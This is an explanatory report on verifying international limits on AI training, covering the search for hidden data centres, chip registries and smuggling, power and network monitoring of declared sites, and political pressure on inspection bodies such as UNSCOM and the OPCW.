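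People can reveal what a building is for, as a human source did with Iraq's calutrons in 1991. Suppose each member of a covert project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 staff then has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 50 staff has a 39 per cent chance. A government can lower both figures by choosing loyal people, watching them and threatening their families. Because it would do this to all staff at once, their decisions would not be independent, and assuming that they are overstates the chance of exposure.

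Rewards might encourage insiders to report a hidden data centre. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme under which people who report financial crimes receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An engineer at a secret military site would also need a safe way to make contact and leave the country. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, since a government could block other channels.

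In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose a verification system with six layers, in which people have a central role. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

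The technical layers can help find a hidden site only if the chips there had the necessary features or devices when they left monitored custody, and much of that technology does not exist yet. Until it does, finding hidden sites would depend mainly on informants, interviews and spies. Governments could start using these quickly, but whistleblowing and interviews both fail if staff stay loyal and lie well, so using the two together may add less than two independent methods would.

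### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, argue that monitors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. A state could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips if it already had them. A search for all data centres would also cover many that have no AI chips, and governments would not want foreigners to enter the ones that run their classified networks. The chips, by contrast, come from a small number of places. Scher and Thiergart still want monitors to watch construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

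The supply chain for advanced AI chips has several chokepoints. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that monitors would have to cover. The chips are also a chokepoint for a covert project, as centrifuge rotors were in Iran.

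Factory records would also give monitors a total to account for, much as UNSCOM had for Iraq's 819 imported missiles. A registry would list every chip by serial number, owner and location, and inspectors would compare it with what they found. If a state had registered a million chips and secretly removed 10,000 of them, inspectors who checked 300 registered chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling would not reveal chips that were never registered.

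A chip could also help prove its location. In one design, trusted servers around the world send it a challenge and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could have another device reply from the declared location while the real chip worked elsewhere.

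Chips that lack secure hardware would need physical inspections and cameras. Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking these chips before any agreement exists, and to encourage small owners to move their chips into large data centres, which would leave fewer places to inspect.

### Chips that nobody has registered

The largest gap in this plan is the stock of chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming a company, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these 4.5 million chips too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for several sites of 100,000 chips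 each.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Governments should be able to locate considerably more, because they could demand sales records and building plans that outside researchers cannot get.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 working paper from the Center for a New American Security, judged that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the restrictions significantly. It also observed that China's long record of smuggling American technology had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of punishment was low even when someone noticed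 the violation.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Indictments and investigative reporting provided evidence for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest.

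These figures show that export controls alone do not keep track of chips, but they are a poor guide to how a registry would perform. American officials were trying to enforce a national law after the chips had left the country, without location checks or China's cooperation. Under an agreement, China would have to declare the smuggled chips along with the rest, and it might be willing to, since many are probably used for ordinary commercial work. But a government that wanted to hide chips from a registry could use its intelligence service and customs officers, which most smugglers cannot.

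Missing chips would be as hard to interpret as Iraq's missing growth medium. Chips fail, companies go bankrupt, and owners scrap old machines without keeping records. If the factory total exceeded the registry by 200,000 chips, the gap could be due to a covert project or to years of careless bookkeeping. Rules on the disposal of broken chips would reduce this problem for new chips but could not fix the records of old ones.

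### Dispersed training

A state could avoid building one conspicuous site by splitting a training run across many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart consider 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, exchanging results over long-distance links. Each would draw about 6 MW, below the size at which Clymer's program worked. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, though with far better connections than a covert network might have. Scher and Thiergart expect a state to tolerate the loss of efficiency, and suggest that even 30 per cent in extra costs would not deter it.

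Dividing the project among 20 sites does give monitors more chances to find part of it. If each site has an independent 10 per cent chance of being found, monitors have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site is 2 per cent, this falls to 33 per cent. Finding one site could lead them to suppliers or staff who know about the others, but otherwise the violator still has 95 per cent of its chips. Twenty sites also need more staff, more deliveries and heavy data traffic between them, all of which intelligence agencies might notice.

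A violator who disperses chips across many sites still has to obtain the same number of them, so dispersal weakens satellite searches much more than chip tracking. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to start tracking chips at the factory. Their approach would work less well if developers learned to train large models on pooled gaming processors, which households own in great numbers and no registry could easily cover. Scher and Thiergart think informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone gathering enough of these processors.

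### Falling computing needs

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. According to Scher and Thiergart, performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the computing that takes 130 MW today would take about 32 MW after three years and less than 10 MW after five and a half.

Better training methods have a larger effect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A site with 3,700 H100s could complete that run in 29 days while using less than 5 MW. If chips had also improved at the usual rate, the site would need only about 1.2 MW.

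Chip tracking is a partial answer. If monitors kept every new chip in the registry, a violator would have only the chips it hid at the start and would miss later gains in performance per watt. It would still benefit from better methods, which it could copy from published research or develop itself. Governments could restrict such research, but research would be harder to monitor than chips and might require much more intrusive monitoring.

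Negotiators could also lower the FLOP ceiling as methods improved, but every reduction forces monitors to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement. Monitors can still count chips at the factory and check them at declared sites when the ceiling falls, although this costs more.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers with more chips also benefit from better methods and may stay ahead. If governments mainly want to prevent a rival from overtaking them, a small hidden site may be tolerable for years. If they fear a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, they need to worry about the first site that can produce an AI with that ability, whatever the site's size.

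### Military, underground and underwater sites

A data centre on a military base would attract less suspicion and be harder for inspectors to enter, because the base has its own guards, power supply and reasons for secrecy. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities for this reason. They also note that American naval vessels have at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so the military could conceivably power a large covert site.

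Building underground can hide the data halls, but the operator still has to bring in chips and get rid of heat. Excavation takes time and leaves spoil, which satellites may see. But as at Yongbyon and Isfahan, analysts might notice the site without knowing what was inside. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

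Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a large model in sealed capsules on the seabed. The sea would cool the capsules well, and submarine cables already carry far more than 150 MW. Satellites probably could not detect the heat except in calm, shallow water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but it would be hard to tell who or what was making the noise.

Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Nobody can reconnect a cable or replace a part inside a sealed capsule, as technicians can on land, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment. Microsoft's full-scale test module drew only 240 kW, so a 150 MW project would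 need the capacity of more than 600 of them.

Building such a site would also be conspicuous. Teague and colleagues count only 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines and so have shipyards with the skills to make the capsules. They estimate that 20 to 30 ships worldwide could lay the power cable, and these ships normally broadcast their positions. They conclude that a violator would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre on land as another kind of industrial site.

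### Domestic chip production

A state with its own chip industry could try to supply a covert project without importing anything. Customs checks would not detect this, just as they failed in Iraq once it had mastered a technique. China is the most important case because it has chip designers such as Huawei and a large manufacturer, SMIC.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no state could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. They add that a chip factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Their argument weakens if computing needs fall far enough for older, simpler chips to suffice.

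A declared factory that understates its output may be a greater danger than a secret one. If a plant made a million chips a year and hid 2 per cent of them, the state would have 100,000 unregistered chips after five years. Monitors would need people or cameras inside the plant to compare the silicon wafers going in with the working and defective chips coming out. They could use purchases of high-bandwidth memory as a second count if other countries still made most of it. A state that also produced the memory could falsify both records, so China's willingness to admit inspectors to its factories would matter more than satellite imagery.

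### Published estimates of success

The most specific estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July 2026 that governments delay superintelligent AI until 2040. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the proposal, reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using the size of large data centres and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group also calculated that a state hiding the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from those chips.

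Both figures come from expert modelling. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its work on covert projects the group's "current best guess" and says many members had different intuitions. The 98.5 per cent figure is far more optimistic than the 78 per cent of chips that Epoch AI could trace to an owner, but governments would have access to private records that Epoch AI lacked.

A violator who hid 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips could also break the ceiling almost immediately. That share is about 300,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten days if they were all H100s. Monitors would therefore almost certainly fail to prevent the prohibited run. If the group is right, however, the violator would still need ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so monitors would have years to find the site before that happened.

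*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but its conclusion too is an expert judgement about systems that nobody has built.

None of these works measures the probability of finding a deliberately hidden site within a given time. Clymer's test measured how well sites in plain view could be recognised, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate combines documented cases with assumptions about undocumented ones. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade a monitoring system. Governments could go further and have one agency secretly set up several modest data centres, without telling the analysts how many. They could then record how many the analysts find and how long it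 takes.

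## Could forbidden work inside a declared data centre be detected?

Monitors don't have to search for a declared data centre, but they still have to find out what its chips are doing. This task, called workload verification, is difficult because a training run that breaks an agreement uses the same chips, cooling and electricity as one that complies, and may differ only in its code and data. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can sample the uranium and measure its enrichment, but a training run produces a file of numbers, called weights, which the operator can encrypt, copy or delete.

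Operators also have reasons to keep inspectors away from that file. A company's weights and training methods may be its most valuable property, and a military data centre may process intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness needed to prove compliance may also make a state less secure. Monitors therefore need checks that reveal very little beyond whether the work follows the rules.

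According to Baker and colleagues, monitors have to establish that the declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and also that the chips did no undeclared work. A check that is good at one of these tasks may be useless for the other.

### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposed the scheme on which much of this research builds. At random moments, software built into each chip would briefly pause the work and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would record its hash, a short string calculated from the data. The hash would not reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. The moments would be random because an operator who could predict them could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

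The operator would also keep a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Monitors would at first receive only hashes of these transcripts. They would then pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, check for tampering and collect the recorded hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to provide a transcript that explained how the corresponding weights were produced.

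Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Monitors would therefore repeat only a few segments, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next, in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, monitors could use the transcript to check how much computation and what kind of data the run had used.

Shavit also estimated the staff required. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and monitors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that uses twice a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. They would need to inspect about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

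The scheme relied on security features that many existing chips lacked, and Shavit did not resolve how to prove that a transcript was genuine. Researchers have since added checks that work from outside the chip.

| Check | What a monitor learns | What stays secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, sealing and filming chips | How much computing the site can do | Code, data and weights | Possible with existing tools |
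| Measuring power | Whether chips are training, and roughly how hard they work | Code, data and weights | Tests on single chips and simulations of whole sites |
| Limiting network traffic | That groups of chips cannot easily join in one large run | Code, data and weights | Proposed, using modified existing equipment |
| Recording network traffic | Whether data the operator presents later are the data that crossed the network | Contents, if the monitor receives only hashes | Designs, with no full hardware demonstration |
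| Logging and recomputing samples | Whether logged work happened as described and follows the rules | Contents, if the shared facility is secure | Proposed, with known ways to fool early versions |

### Counting chips and their hours

Inspectors could start by visiting a declared data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately. Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors check the building for hidden rooms during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. For operators that refuse to admit foreigners, Shavit suggests removing the devices that store data and then taking a sample of the chips to a neutral site.

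A chip count shows the most work a data centre could have done, but not what that work was. In the next step, which researchers call compute accounting, the operator lists what the chips did, monitors verify as much of the list as they can, and both sides then calculate whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

For example, 100,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours, or about 10²⁶ FLOP at the rate used earlier for hidden sites. If monitors can verify 95 per cent of that time, the operator could still perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the rest. At that pace, it would take about 19 months to reach a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about six days to reach a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. So the accuracy monitors need depends mainly on the ceiling.

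### What power measurements show

When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate, exchange results and calculate again, in a cycle that takes about a second. The site's power use rises and falls with the cycle. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, involves a changing mix of requests and produces no such regular pattern. A meter outside the chips can record the difference without reading any data.

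In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and for three of these the program detected at least 99 per cent of cases.

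*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's own readings, which require no extra equipment but come from hardware the operator controls. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares this study with Gargiulo and Kulp's. Rahman and Tajdari's program reached 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions, but its detection rate fell to 43 per cent against one disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against a similar disguise, until they added a test for the moment when training updates the weights.

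Both programs had learned from examples of training, so they might miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. His program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Monitors could ignore alarms affecting only a few chips, since a large run needs thousands at once, but Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a very small model.

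The recordings of permitted work are a more serious weakness, because an operator could secretly train a model while monitors are recording. Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of disguised training completely, and no alarm revealed the fault. UNSCOM had a similar problem in Iraq, where errors in the baseline made later monitoring look more reliable than it was.

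A meter for every chip would also be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter for a whole site, taking as few as two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide its training runs, their program detected at least 96 per cent of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training's regular power cycle, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small experiments, this method required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. However, the power data for the site were synthetic, and other machinery with a similar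 cycle would also set off the alarm.

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much hidden work took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why. The energy needed for an operation varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work consists of *C* operations and could honestly cost anywhere from *r*₁ to *r*₂ joules each. An operator can do it at the lower cost and spend the difference on hidden operations costing *r*₃ joules each. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the energy allows up to

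hidden operations = *C* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *r*₃,

provided the chips have time for them. If the declared work could cost 1 to 1.5 joules per operation and hidden operations cost 1 joule each, the operator could hide half as much work as it declared.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chip that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. An actual schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity. With further restrictions, including letting monitors repeat the declared work under known conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would equal the work of 5,900 chips, enough for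 a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days. Power measurements are therefore much more useful for catching large training runs than for auditing every operation.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

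Suppose that 128 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and that a token takes four bytes. The group needs an outside connection of about one megabyte a second. If it tried to help train a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, it might have to exchange 200 gigabytes in every cycle. Over that connection, each exchange would take more than two days instead of about a second.

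Scher and Thiergart think that limiting data exchange between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to code, though inspectors would have to monitor the cables. Compressing the data or exchanging it less often would weaken the limit. A group could also train a smaller model by itself, but a group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach even 10²⁴ FLOP.

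Recording the traffic between chips could reveal more. Baker and colleagues describe network taps that would copy a random sample of it for analysts to compare with the declared work. The strongest version would require redesigning connecting hardware that companies keep secret or package with the chips. Taps further away would capture less of the traffic, and any encrypted traffic they captured would be useless unless the operator shared the key.

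*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the connections between the data centre and the outside world instead. A gateway on every cable would overwrite the spare fields where an operator could hide a message, and would release data on a fixed schedule so that the timing could not carry one. It would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the monitor. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, would let each side check what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had made.

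Monitors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to present the matching data inside a secure facility. The gateway is meant to keep the operator from getting the results of a prohibited run out unnoticed, though it would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues identify a large remaining leak. Repeating an AI's calculations does not always produce identical text, so an operator could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More reproducible software would reduce the leak.

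The design also assumes that no hidden radio or cable carries data out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the design in software and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

### Recomputing a sample

Shavit's idea of repeating a few segments of work depends on sampling. Suppose that an operator has logged a year's work as a million segments and that 1 per cent of them are false. If monitors recompute *k* segments chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one false segment is

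*P* = 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

If one segment in 100 were false, monitors would need to check 299 randomly chosen segments for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. That is about 0.03 per cent of a log of a million segments, and a log ten times as long would need almost the same number. If only one segment in 1,000 were false, they would need to check about 3,000. The operator has to submit hashes of the whole log before monitors choose the sample. Otherwise, it could correct the chosen segments before handing them over.

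The calculation assumes that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If the test worked only half the time, monitors would need to recompute 598 segments. Honest repeats of the same training run can produce slightly different weights because hardware calculations vary slightly, so monitors have to accept small discrepancies. Researchers have also found ways to construct fake transcripts that pass the original version of the test. Shavit suggests making the operator commit to its data and settings before the run begins, and keeping some of the monitors' tests secret.

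The result also does not cover work missing from the log. If an operator trains a prohibited model and leaves the run out of the log, monitors could recompute every logged segment and find no fault. Monitors therefore have to compare the log with the number of chips and the hours they ran. Snapshots from the chips could also expose an omission, if the operator has not disabled the snapshots.

An operator could try to account for the time spent on forbidden work by exaggerating how long its declared work took. Suppose the log lists ten minutes for a segment, but the same number of chips in the trusted facility finish it in nine. Across a site of 100,000 H100s, a difference of that size would free the equivalent of 10,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Chip failures or other innocent causes may explain part of the difference, so monitors would need to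 know how often chips of that kind normally fail.

Recomputation gives monitors the most detailed evidence about declared work, but it also carries the greatest risk of exposing the operator's secrets to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor supply and run the computers in the trusted facility while the operator controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. In the simplest arrangement, the only information to leave would be whether the work had passed. The monitor might not trust chips made in the operator's country, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating them in software could take about 10,000 times as much computation.

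### Training, ordinary use and small jobs

An agreement that limited large training runs but allowed inference could rely heavily on power meters and traffic limits. They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on a particular kind of training or use. A model learning to write computer attacks may produce the same power pattern as one learning to translate, so monitors would have to examine the data or test the finished model. In some training methods, the model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones, so much of the run is inference.

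AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a model, and expected that some chips would have to be exempt from his logging system at first. Every exemption leaves chip-hours that monitors cannot account for. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking whether declared work makes sense for the organisation. For example, an AI company that claimed to spend a billion dollars on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

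An operator could also disguise one long run as many short ones, each starting with the weights the previous one had produced. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start with random weights generated by a known procedure, so that monitors can recognise a model that has already been trained. But developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so a workable rule would have to let them do so while adding the earlier computation to the total.

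A government could also spread the run across several companies, so that auditing any one of them would cover only a small part of it. Monitors would then have to treat all the companies' chips as one stock and inspect more of them. Even then, the declared sites' records would be incomplete if chips at undeclared sites also took part.

If negotiators lower the ceiling as training methods improve, monitors will have to inspect many more chips. For a world with ten million H100s, Shavit's figures imply that enforcing a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6,000 chip inspections a year. Lowering the limit to one-fiftieth of that, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would raise the number about 50-fold, to about 299,000.

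New methods can also make the instruments obsolete. The meter that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated detects chips working in step, so it might miss a method that has them work more independently. Kimpson's single-chip monitor would need new recordings whenever an operator introduced a new kind of permitted work, and each recording would give the operator another chance to corrupt it. An agreement would therefore need a technical body with the authority to revise its tests. UNSCOM's import lists were rarely revised, and that pace would be far too slow for AI.

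### Cost and preparation time

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its co-authors, calls for a serious effort and allows five years for it. It sets out two ways to record the work. One uses confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while certifying which program processed them. The other uses new network equipment. In both, the operator submits hashes of the data and later reveals the data inside a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

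The Oxford report estimates that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. The report gives no total cost and acknowledges many unanswered questions about how difficult and expensive the network version would be and how long it would take.

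Baker and colleagues estimate that close monitoring might require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. If the chips turned out to have unfixable security flaws, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

This research has received tiny funding in comparison. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices that would oversee AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware-based methods. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of these devices in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

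Power measurement is the best supported of the newer tools because of tests published in 2026, although the evidence comes from single chips and simulations. Confidential computing is already on sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run safety tests without exposing the data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that it needs more research before governments could rely on it for monitoring, mainly because current versions do not support work spread across several chips, and leading training runs use hundreds or thousands.

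### Inspectors or secure hardware

Secure hardware could limit how often foreigners enter a data centre, but its record is poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security component that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A state trying to deceive monitors would have far more resources than a student, and the chips would be in its own buildings. If it also controlled the factory that made them, it could build in a weakness.

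Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors can count chips, watch cables and check that nobody has opened a sealed server. Even Shavit's scheme, which uses the chips' own software, needs inspectors to look for tampering, because most physical attacks on a chip leave damage that would be very hard to hide. Temporary access to an operator's code would also help monitors record what permitted work looks like.

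But access exposes more secrets. An inspector who sees the layout of a military data centre may learn how large its projects are, even without seeing any data. Escorts and limits on what inspectors carry can reduce this risk, as they have in nuclear arms control.

The IAEA knew almost at once when North Korea and Iran withdrew access, but if a state extracted the secret keys from its chips, monitors might keep receiving false reports that looked authentic. An agreement that relied on secure chips would therefore still need inspectors to open randomly chosen servers, at least until the hardware had survived years of attempts to break it.

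## Can a standing monitoring body withstand political pressure?

Inspectors who open servers or watch factory gates work for organisations that governments fund, staff and can close. Governments have pressured such bodies by spying through them, removing their leaders, ending their mandates and ignoring their findings. In the main cases of each kind, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, not the inspected state, applied the pressure.

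### Spying through UNSCOM

UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, aircraft and equipment, and the United States supplied a large share. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had secretly used the stations that relayed radio signals from UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to the newspaper, some of the technicians who built and maintained the stations were intelligence operatives. UNSCOM's leaders reportedly did not know about the operation.

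UNSCOM had knowingly run a separate listening operation with help from several governments to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM with intelligence but denied using it to undermine Iraq's government.

Iraq had claimed for years that the inspectors were spies, and the reports gave that claim some support. UNMOVIC later described a strong perception that UNSCOM was "compromised and under the influence of the US". The reports came as the Council was deciding whether inspectors should return to Iraq, and they made it harder for UNSCOM's supporters to argue for sending it back.

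The UN inspectors encrypted their communications mainly to keep Iraq from reading them. One member state helped provide the encryption, and the inspectors accepted that the most capable intelligence services could probably read their messages. A body monitoring AI chips could not accept that risk, because those services would belong to the states it was monitoring.

### The removal of José Bustani

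The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention comply with it. In 2000 the members unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, accused him of mismanagement and asked him to resign. He refused, and an American motion of no confidence failed in the executive council. In April a special conference of the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

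Bustani believed that the United States wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors could have worked there, which might have weakened the case for war. American officials insisted that the reason was his management. The OPCW was short of money and had cut back its inspections in 2001, so both explanations may be partly true.

In July 2003 the tribunal that hears the OPCW's employment disputes ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that officials cannot be independent if member states can dismiss them at will. Bustani received compensation, but a successor had already held his job for about a year.

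The United States had less success with Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general of the IAEA, who had contradicted it over Iraq. It opposed his reappointment in 2005 but gave up after finding too little support among other governments. In both cases, whether the director kept the job depended on how other members voted. A single fixed term would give a government less opportunity to threaten a director, especially if a tribunal had to find misconduct before a dismissal took effect.

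### Mandates that expire

In August 2015 the Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for mustard agent attacks. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mandate. Two days later the investigators held the Syrian government responsible for releasing the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the investigation ended.

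Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. They had stayed away for safety reasons. Russia favoured a rival text that would have extended the mandate but required the investigators to review their conclusions. Only four Council members voted for it.

The panel of experts that reported on violations of UN sanctions against North Korea ended in a similar way. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's annual renewal, while 13 Security Council members voted for it and China abstained. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

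Other governments arranged for part of each body's work to continue elsewhere. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed a team to report on the sanctions against North Korea. North Korea called the team illegitimate. The team has no UN mandate, so governments that distrust its members can dismiss its reports more easily.

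Russia could end both mandates by vetoing their renewal because they had expiry dates. A mandate with no end date continues until the Council passes a resolution to close it, so one veto can preserve it. The mandate to monitor Iraq had no end date, which helps explain why it survived years of disagreement in the Council and nearly four years without access. Under the 2015 agreement with Iran, sanctions would similarly return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so one veto could restore them. But a mandate with no end date cannot make a state admit inspectors or make other governments pay for them.

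### Ignored findings and unwelcome ones

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003 UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq, 88 of them new to inspectors. Governments sent it tips about underground facilities and mobile laboratories, and it tried to follow up as many as it could. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the IAEA had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

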